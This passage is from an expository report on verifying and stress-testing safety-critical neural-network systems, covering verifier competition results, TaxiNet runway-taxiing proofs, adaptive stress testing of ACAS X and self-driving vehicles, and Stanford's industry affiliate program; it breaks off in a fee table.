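The overall figure of 94 percent is harder to interpret, because many of the queries are easy. One entrant, SuperSimple, only searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, without any splitting. It still solved 46 percent. A selection of the results for α,β-CROWN shows where the difficulty lies:

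| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after small changes to an image | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
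| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 queries in all, and 77 of these concerned the vision transformers, which are tiny by comparison with VGG-16. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The choice of queries matters a great deal, and the organizers of the transformer set had removed those that simple bound propagation could prove. But transformers are also harder in themselves, because they multiply calculated values by one another and apply softmax, and neither operation breaks down into a few straight pieces as a ReLU does.

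### Wrong answers

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer openly describes its UNSAT answers as unsound. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result:

| Tool | Incorrect results in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
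| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include cases in which a tool claimed a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes many of its penalties to a last-minute bug that caused such failures. These failures are embarrassing but not dangerous, since nobody would approve a system because of them. A false UNSAT is dangerous and harder to catch. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a counterexample. If none does, the false UNSAT earns 10 points.

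ACT came tenth overall, but on the vision transformers it reported that the property held in all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. ACT may have a better method for transformers. But the competition was unlikely to catch wrong answers here, because the organizers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples from this set.

Two other sets test soundness directly. One contains networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, much like those in the NP-completeness proof for Reluplex. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the other and hid counterexamples in it that standard searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake of 2026 on that set.

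Rounding has also complicated the scoring. In 2025, the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings, one strict and one with a small tolerance, and two tools swapped places between them. With a tolerance, one tool may correctly prove a property while another finds a "violation" that exists only because of the tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs a tolerance of up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points, but it does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require certificates for UNSAT answers.

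### The distance to language models

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading language models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

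The first ratio, by which verifiers have covered half the distance since 2017, understates the gap. The proofs for VGG-16 cover much less of the network's behavior than the ACAS Xu proofs did. An ACAS Xu property may apply to every encounter in which the intruder is more than 55,900 feet away and much slower. Each VGG-16 property concerns one photograph and slight changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel, so its proof guarantees nothing about other photographs.

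The transformers are a fairer comparison because they share the architecture of language models. The competition's examples have only two or three layers and classify just 60 to 62 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 queries within the limit of 100 seconds per query.

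The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to checking language. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The other deals with medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with a single hidden layer then sorts the lists into two classes. To write the specification, researchers generated reworded versions of a sentence, converted them into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier checks whether the network assigns the right class to every point in the box.

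α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries and found violations in 662. Some of the violations may be harmless, because a box also contains points that match no sentence at all. A proof has the opposite limitation: it covers the rewordings that the researchers generated, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the language model that produces them.

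## TaxiNet: verifying an aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centerline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed it for a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the *crosstrack error*, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline, and the *heading error*, the angle between its nose and the centerline. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

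Several research groups have analyzed versions of TaxiNet, mostly in the flight simulator X-Plane. In the version that Stanford researchers verified, a simulated Cessna taxis at 5 meters per second, and the steering angle is

φ = −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ

Here p is the estimated crosstrack error in meters and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees, both positive to the right. If the aircraft is 5 meters right of the centerline and points straight ahead, the formula gives −3.7 degrees, a gentle left turn. If the network always estimates the aircraft's position as 2 meters too far to the right, the aircraft settles 2 meters left of the centerline, well inside the edges, which are 10 meters out. But if the network mistakes 5 meters right for 5 meters left, the aircraft steers toward the edge.

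The steering formula seems sound. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues reran simulations in which a TaxiNet prototype had failed, replacing the network's estimates of position and heading with the true values. The aircraft then met its requirement every time, so the failures all came from the network.

### Why images are harder to specify

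For ACAS Xu, an engineer can describe a class of encounters by giving a range for each of the network's five inputs, and nearly every combination within those ranges is a possible encounter. Boeing's network takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, each made up of 216,000 numbers. An engineer can give a range for each of these numbers too, but almost every combination is colored noise. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that not every array of pixel values is a valid image of the real world.

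If the engineer lets every pixel vary freely, the verifier will almost certainly find a violation, but in an image that no camera would record. Allowing only slight changes to one photograph, as in the verifier competition, does not help much either, because the aircraft is moving and a second later the camera's view has changed.

The engineer wants to cover every image the camera could take from a given position, such as 3 meters left of the centerline with the aircraft's nose pointing straight ahead. Nobody has a formula for the set of these images, because it depends on the clouds, the time of day, the condition of the paint and whatever else is on the runway.

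### A generator in place of the camera

In 2021, Sydney Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer proposed training a second network to produce the images. (Sydney Katz and Guy Katz, who worked on Reluplex, are different people.) A verifier can then use everything the second network can produce as the set of possible images.

The Stanford team first shrank the images, using a method that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had developed for the same runway in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. The program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grayscale and divides it into 128 squares. It averages only the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which presumably helps to preserve thin painted lines. It then shifts all the values so that their average is always 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to overall brightness.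 The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and Julian and colleagues needed only 32 ReLUs to process it.

In 400 ordinary simulations, the controller brought the aircraft to within about a meter of the centerline after 20 seconds. All the runs were set between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so they don't show how it performs in dim light.

To produce such images, the Stanford team trained a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator takes the aircraft's crosstrack and heading errors, along with some random numbers, and produces an image. The other network learns to distinguish these images from ones rendered in X-Plane, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The random numbers are hidden variables that account for differences between images with the same crosstrack and heading errors.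 For example, the camera may capture a dash of the centerline or a gap between dashes, depending on how far along the runway the aircraft is.

There are two hidden variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that their first generator had 2.76 million parameters. They trained a simpler one with 232,000 parameters to imitate it, to make verification feasible.

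The team then connected the generator's output to the controller's input, forming one larger network in which the 128 pixels are internal values. Its only four inputs are the two errors and the two hidden variables. That is one fewer than an ACAS Xu network has, and an engineer can again describe a situation by giving a range for each input. The joined network is still used as a test case, and Ladner and colleagues included it in the 2026 verifier competition.

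### Following the aircraft down the runway

The rest of the method is the closed-loop reachability analysis that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for collision avoidance, again in one-second steps. The marked cells come from a 128-by-128 grid of positions and headings, with each cell covering about 17 centimeters and half a degree. For each cell, the verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angles that the joined network can give for any values of the hidden variables, rather than a list of possible advisories.

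The team wanted to prove two properties: that the aircraft stays on the runway, and that it ends up near the centerline. No controller can keep the aircraft on the runway from every starting cell, because an aircraft at the edge that is pointing outward will leave the runway before the steering can take effect. The guarantee therefore covers only the cells from which the marked region never reaches the edge. For the second property, the team started from every position within 10 meters of the centerline and every heading within 10 degrees of it. The marked region shrank toward the centerline and stopped changing after 22 seconds, when it covered 661 of the 16,384 cells.

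In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak found in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* that much of this final region was an artifact of the method. Suppose the headings in a cell run from 2 to 2.5 degrees and the steering angles from −4 to −2. At this speed, a second of steering changes the heading by about the steering angle. The method combines the largest heading with the weakest correction, which gives a possible heading of 0.5 degrees, even if the network corrects the largest headings most strongly. The program then rounds the result outward to whole cells, so the error grows with every step. From a single starting cell, it marked 55 cells after two steps.

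Cai and colleagues kept track of which steering angle belongs to which state and analyzed two steps at a time before rounding. Their program marked 25 cells from the same start, and its final region had 240 cells instead of 661.

The rounding can also make a worse controller easier to verify, which gives an engineer who wants an easy proof a reason to choose it. The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated car that brakes by camera. When the car made 20 decisions per second, they could not determine whether it would be safe from 38.7 percent of the starting states. At 5 decisions per second, this fell to 3.5 percent, although the slower controller failed from a few more states. A car hardly moves in a twentieth of a second, so rounding its position to a whole cell each time adds a lot of false movement.

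### What the generator leaves out

All these proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. They guarantee nothing about other images the real camera might capture, however tight the calculation. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety under the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The Stanford team proposed checking the generator with a recall metric, which estimates how much of the range of plausible images it captures. This is the right quantity to measure, but the check needs genuine images for comparison. If a kind of image is missing from both the training data and the comparison images, the generator will score well without being able to produce it. Akinwande and colleagues later measured how closely the generator reproduces X-Plane images it has not seen. The smaller generator scored 0.849 on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means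 identical. That score is an average over ordinary images, so it is weak evidence of how well the generator reproduces the rare image that would fool the network.

The hidden variables also have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can say which clouds or times of day the range from −0.8 to 0.8 covers. An airport therefore could not use that range to decide when the aircraft may taxi.

Experiments on the larger versions of TaxiNet suggest what a generator might miss. Fremont and colleagues ran about 4,000 simulations of Boeing's prototype with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55 percent of the runs, and in 9 percent it left the runway. Some of the failures had predictable causes. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and the aircraft veered off where another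 runway crossed the test runway and the painted markings disappeared.

It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was easy to see. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow came into view shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared. A generator trained only on morning images would never produce that shadow, and a verifier could then prove a network safe even though it fails on sunny afternoons. Of these cases, the crossing runway is the most similar to worn paint, and it would cause the same problem for a generator trained only on complete markings.

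Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to as much as 86 percent and cut runway departures to 0.5 percent. The retrained aircraft still typically strayed several meters at the crossing.

Chakraborty and Bansal avoided the generator by using the simulator directly. They rendered a full-size image at each point on a grid of about a million combinations of sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, and calculated which starting points would eventually lead the aircraft off the runway. Many failures began near the edge with the nose pointing away from the centerline, where little of the runway was in view. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds that TaxiNet sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centerline, and that on some runways it did better at night because the centerline lights were on.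 This method can handle Boeing's large images and exposes failures that a small generator's blurred images would hide. But it proves nothing about positions between the grid points, and each calculation covers only the conditions the researchers chose to render.

### Error rates in place of images

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took a quite different approach to Boeing's network, which has 24 layers and was far too large for the Stanford method. They ran it on 11,108 images from Boeing, for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its mistakes. They then replaced both the camera and the network with the error rates. For the heading, which they divided into three classes, the rates were:

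| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five classes of sideways position. One can calculate the chance of each outcome from these rates, a simple controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's movement. An aircraft that is centered and straight should keep going straight, but because of the network's errors it does so only 61 percent of the time, and otherwise turns right (27 percent) or left (12 percent). After a mistaken right turn, it turns right again about 4 percent of the time, which in this model takes it past the permitted 35 degrees. An aircraft that starts centered and straight therefore has about a 1 percent chance of breaking that limit within two steps.

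A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all such paths. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second, because the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the images. The result is more useful than a failed proof, since it shows how likely a failure is.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the 11,108 images are representative and that conditions do not change. The error rates therefore don't account for shadows missing from the images. The rates are also estimates. In 398 images from the far left of the taxiway, the network never placed the aircraft right of the centerline, so the model gives this dangerous mistake a probability of zero. But a true rate of 0.75 percent would be consistent with that count at 95 percent confidence. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for only four steps because longer runs exceeded their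 two-hour limit.

A less obvious assumption is that the network's error at each step is independent of its earlier errors. Independent errors partly cancel out, but a real shadow stays in view for many seconds and may push every estimate the same way. The generator method handles this better because its proof covers every sequence of hidden values, including any that would cause errors in the same direction at every step.

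Lighting has a large effect on these probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading class right in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centerline in 40 steps, if it starts centered and straight with a probability of at least 90 percent:

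| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random at each step | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the images, as was done earlier. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The figure for bright images could also be wrong for particular bright days, since it may average clear afternoons with a shadow and mornings without one.

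*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a compromise between the two approaches. Its method measures estimation errors on simulated images, as a statistical analysis would, but assumes that the worst of them can occur at any moment. The engineer chooses what share of the measured errors to cover, and the region of unsafe states grows with that share. The guarantee would still not cover an image that causes a larger error than any in the test set.

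### Image models with named conditions

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tried to give the generator's hidden variables a meaning. Their replacement, which they call a stochastic world model, takes as input the aircraft's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. Each quantity has a stated range, so a proof would cover a definite set of conditions. Training is simpler than for a GAN, because the simulator records these quantities with every image and the model only has to reproduce the image. With 50,000 parameters, the model reproduced unseen runway images more accurately than either of the 2021 generators, and a version with 231,000 raised the similarity score to 0.904.

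For taxiing, they tested only image quality. Their new proofs concern the braking car. Using the older generator for that system, they settled all 10,000 starting cells, including those Cai and colleagues had left open. They proved 6,536 safe and found failures in 3,464. Most of those failures were unavoidable, since in nearly a third of the starting states even full braking from the first moment would not stop the car in time. The analysis took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 32-by-32-pixel images. With their own model and color images, they had settled about 82 percent of the cells after 550 hours, though with a simpler vision network than the original benchmark uses.

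Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model on simulated images, and they note that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. They suggest training on real camera images next. Someone would still have to decide beforehand which physical quantities to include, which is hard to get right. Fremont and colleagues included an adjustable tire mark on the runway, then removed it after finding that its effect was negligible. They had no setting for the aircraft's shadow, and suspected the shadow was a problem only after the network had failed.

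## Adaptive stress testing: searching for likely failures

Suppose an engineer wants to show by simulation, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10 million runs. If the failure rate were p, the chance of n random runs without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. The engineer therefore needs about 30 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 47 million runs in total.

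In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 random simulations of a self-driving truck, which took 26 hours. At that rate, 30 million runs would take about 45 years. More computers would shorten the wait, but the engineer would have to repeat the runs after every significant change to the software.

A proof is usually not feasible for software as complex as the truck's. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) concludes that black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems.

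Adaptive stress testing (AST) makes better use of each run by steering the simulation toward failure. The tester controls the disturbances, which are everything the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as sensor errors or the movements of other people. An algorithm then learns which disturbances make the system fail.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable path to failure, because finding just any failure isn't much use. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, when no driver could avoid it.

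### The objective and the reward

AST needs a disturbance model, which gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. Engineers base this model on data or expert judgment. For a run with disturbances x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, AST maximizes

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

on the condition that the run ends in a failure. This is a Markov decision process, like the one behind the ACAS Xu tables, but with the roles reversed. The system under test stays fixed, and the algorithm makes decisions for the environment.

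The algorithm learns from a reward with three parts:

- a bonus R if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty of −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure
- log p(x | s) for each disturbance along the way

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, which is what learning algorithms of this kind maximize.

In an invented example, a car brakes for a pedestrian and would stop 9 meters away with a perfect sensor. The real sensor measures the distance three times, and each error follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 meter. For simplicity, each meter of overestimate brings the car one meter closer, so it hits the pedestrian if the errors add up to at least 9 meters. The bonus is 100 and the penalty is 10 per meter.

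| Errors (meters) | Outcome | Sum of log-probabilities | Bonus or penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | stops 9 meters away | −2.8 | −90 | −92.8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | stops 6 meters away | −4.3 | −60 | −64.3 |
| 9, 0, 0 | collision | −43.3 | +100 | 56.7 |
| 3, 3, 3 | collision | −16.3 | +100 | 83.7 |

Both failure paths earn the bonus, but the last path scores highest because three errors of 3 meters are about 500 billion times as likely as a single error of 9 meters. The penalty guides the algorithm toward that path by giving errors of 1 meter a better score than no errors, even though they don't cause a collision.

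The size of the bonus and penalty matters. With no bonus and a penalty of only 1 per meter, the more likely collision would score −16.3 and the error-free run −11.8, so the algorithm would learn to introduce no errors.

### How the search works

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X that the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied as compiled programs. They could not read the internal state of these programs, so they controlled the simulation through *seeds*, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so the search can return to any earlier moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the seeds that led there.

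To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds that earlier runs have tried. At each moment, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c × √(log N / n). Here Q is the average reward that followed this seed, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited this moment, and c is a constant.
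2. On reaching a moment that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
3. Use the reward to update Q for every seed chosen from the tree, and start again.

The square root favors seeds that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one seed has averaged −600 over 50 tries and another −700 over 2 tries. With c = 100, as in this study, the formula gives about −572 for the first and −559 for the second, so the search tries the second seed again. The search also adds new seeds slowly. After 100 visits to the same moment, it has tried only about 25 seeds, because it must repeat a seed to estimate what tends to follow from it.

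The alternative is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network receives the state of the simulation and proposes a disturbance. Training makes the network more likely to propose disturbances that earned high rewards. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas neighboring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. However, the version researchers used for cars needs access to the simulator's state.

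### ACAS X and TCAS

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS and, like it, advises climbs and descents. Every simulated aircraft carried the system and had perfect sensors. Pilots obeyed every advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. Only the pilots' own maneuvers were random, with probabilities from a statistical model based on US radar data.

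Researchers testing ACAS X searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions likely to lead to a conflict, and found near midair collisions in 18. With three aircraft, they found them in 25 of 100. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in two-aircraft encounters. The 18 percent rate measures how well the search works, not how often ACAS X fails, because the search algorithm chose the maneuvers.

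Many of the failures had a combination of causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued an advisory but before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others happened only when pilots flew in ways they almost never do, such as maneuvering hard against the advisory before obeying it.

The most useful discovery came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. Occasionally all three received conflicting messages, and the system gave them all the same climb rate to follow. They drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

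To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators with the same seeds, one with each system. They changed the reward so that the algorithm looked for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Each search covered 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Searched for | Failure paths | Starting positions that led to them |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
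| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued advisories just as they crossed in altitude, then reversed them, and the pilots' delayed responses made the aircraft cross twice more. VerticalCAS had failed in much the same way before its developers limited the number of reversals. ACAS X did worse in some encounters with fast climbs or descents because it waits longer before alerting the pilots. Waiting longer also spares them many unnecessary alerts.

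The counts favor ACAS X but are poor evidence of how much safer it is. Several failure paths can start from the same position and be nearly identical, and a search does not sample encounters in proportion to how often they occur. Ordinary simulation is a better way to estimate the difference in safety. Lee and colleagues quote results in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near midair collision by 17 percent over 75 million simulated encounters, and by 20 and 54 percent on two smaller sets. The searches were more useful for showing the developers how the remaining collisions happen. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA accepted as a standard in September 2018.

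### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic, and treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind. At each step, the algorithm chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. In the model of these disturbances, pedestrians usually held their course, and large accelerations or errors were unlikely.

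The team compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning in three situations. A reward closer to zero means a likelier path to the collision.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 meters from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One, 4 meters from the middle of the car's lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
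| Two, crossing from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needed less than 1 percent as many steps as tree search. This is true of the first and last rows, but the figure for the middle row is 43 percent. They had also multiplied the tree search average by 100 to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in its results. A single tree search in the middle row took only about 18,500 steps to find a collision.

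The evidence that reinforcement learning finds likelier collisions is more convincing. Tree search had trouble setting unnecessary sensor errors to exactly zero, and many tiny errors added up. But after the team removed these errors from the calculation, tree search's rewards were −71, −15 and −104, all still worse than reinforcement learning's.

In the first and last situations, a pedestrian turned toward the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and noted that such collisions are no help to an engineer trying to improve the car. In the middle situation, the pedestrian walked straight across. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it reacted too late. This is a fault in the car, and Koren and colleagues suggest that it also monitor the area beyond the curb.

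The search had worked as specified, since the specification counted every collision as a failure. Finding only the collisions that are the car's fault requires a formal definition of fault, which Koren and colleagues left for later work. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) used the same crosswalk with a modified reward.

### A commercial truck

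Koren and colleagues acknowledged that the driver model in their crosswalk test was easy to defeat. Until 2026, it was unclear whether AST would also work on a commercial driving system. Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, tested one in a simulation in which a car cuts in front of a truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 meter plus 2 percent of the distance to the car, or 2 meters for a car 50 meters ahead.

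With random errors, the commercial system had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the basic Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40 percent. After training on 1,000 runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. When the team shifted the car's cut-in point by 5 meters in either direction, the same learned errors caused a collision every time.

Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on sequences of errors. After each round, it keeps the 30 percent of sequences that brought the truck closest to a collision and trains on those. Only 3.1 percent of its runs ended in a collision, but the average log-probability of these was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. AST had converged on one pattern of large errors that reliably caused a crash and had missed much likelier ones. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that the path AST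 returns is the most probable, even though AST is designed to find that path.

The diffusion method's nine collisions also show why engineers have to examine failures individually. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, whatever its software did. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found no near midair collision. They say it is uncertain whether no collision was possible or the search missed one. Unlike a verifier's UNSAT answer, a search that finds no failure therefore does not prove that none exists.

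An AST search that finds no failure doesn't even provide the statistical evidence that random testing does. The figure of thirty million runs holds only if each run is an independent sample from the disturbance model, but AST chooses its runs based on the results of earlier ones. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on these methods lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

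A failure that AST finds may exist only in the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, warns that failures found in simulators and other substitutes that are easier to test often do not transfer to the real system. Its method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then uses the corrected predictions to choose the next tests. The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

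The disturbance model can also mislead an engineer in a less obvious way, by treating related errors as independent. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed for TaxiNet's errors. In the braking example, the chance that one measurement is more than a meter too long is 16 percent. The chance that three independent measurements are all too long by that much is 0.4 percent. But if the errors all come from the same badly mounted sensor, the chance may be close to 16 percent. AST would then rank a common failure far below rarer ones.

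Warner and colleagues treated their model as a requirement, so they did not have to measure real sensor errors. They argue that a truck whose sensor meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. The argument is reasonable if the requirement also limits how long an error may persist, but theirs specifies only the error's size.

### From a failure path to a failure rate

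A regulator usually wants to know how often a system will fail, which a single path cannot show. There may be millions of slightly different paths to the same collision, and together they may be much more probable than the most likely path to a different collision. These studies also report probability densities, which can rank paths but do not give the chance that one occurs. For example, Lee and colleagues give one encounter a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is not the probability that it occurs on a given flight.

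Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate. The engineer draws disturbances from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by giving each failure the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, including runs without a failure.

In the braking example, the true probability of a collision is about one in ten million. The most likely failure path has three errors of 3 meters, so the engineer can draw each error from a bell curve centered on 3 instead of 0. About half the runs then end in a collision. If S is the sum of the errors, the weight of a collision is e^(13.5 − 3S). A collision with S = 9 counts as 0.0000014 of a collision, and one with S = 10 counts as about a twentieth of that.

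With 1,000 such runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percent. Random simulation would need about 1.7 billion runs to be as precise. But this depends on choosing q well. If the engineer centered the errors on the unlikely path of 9, 0 and 0, half the runs would still end in a collision, but the estimate would usually be far too low.

Overlooking a type of failure causes the same problem. Suppose the car also has an accident when the errors add up to −9 meters or less, because it brakes so early that another car hits it from behind. This doubles the true failure rate. But with errors centered on 3, a thousand runs will almost certainly include none of these accidents, so the estimate stays at one in ten million and its standard error doesn't reflect the missed accidents. If AST keeps finding the same pattern, as it did with the truck, an engineer who builds q around that pattern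 may badly underestimate the risk.

Researchers therefore want methods that find every important type of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) evaluates a generator of failures by how many of its runs end in a collision, how well they match the most common types, and how much of the full variety they cover. The last two measures require a good sample of real failures for comparison. Random simulation can supply that sample if the system fails fairly often, but not if it fails once in ten million runs.

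### The textbook and the course

Kochenderfer, Corso, Robert Moss and Sydney Katz, who worked on the TaxiNet generator, have collected these methods in a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*. A bookseller scheduled the electronic edition for 10 November 2026, but a free PDF had circulated for more than a year. A talk at JuliaCon 2025, a conference for users of the Julia programming language, applied the book's methods to aircraft collision avoidance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies AST to maritime systems.

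Sydney Katz also teaches a Stanford course on the subject, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*. According to the course description, students begin by fitting models to data, checking those models and writing specifications. They then learn to search for failures and estimate failure probabilities, and finish with formal methods such as reachability analysis.

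## The industry affiliate program

Torc Robotics, which worked with Stanford researchers on the truck simulations, also belongs to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's industrial affiliate program. Companies in such programs pay an annual fee to support a group's research and in return get regular contact with its professors and students. Stanford has had rules for these programs since 1982. The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019) reported that 68 departments took part, with fees from $15,000 to $500,000 a year.

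Membership differs from a research contract. According to Stanford University's *For Companies*, a company that sponsors research usually pays for an agreed project in one professor's lab and gets the first right to license any resulting inventions or software. An affiliate pays its fee into a pool that the program's professors control. It can't commission specific work and gets no first right to license the results.

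To join, a company signs a standard agreement, which Stanford's contracts office and the dean of the school must also sign. Little besides the membership level is negotiable.

### Fees and benefits

The center's early membership document offered two levels, while its *Industry Partnership & Membership Program*, dated 5 February 2026, offers three.

| | Early Associate | Early Core | 2026 Supporter | 2026 Associate | 2026 Strategic |
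|---|---|---|---|---|---|
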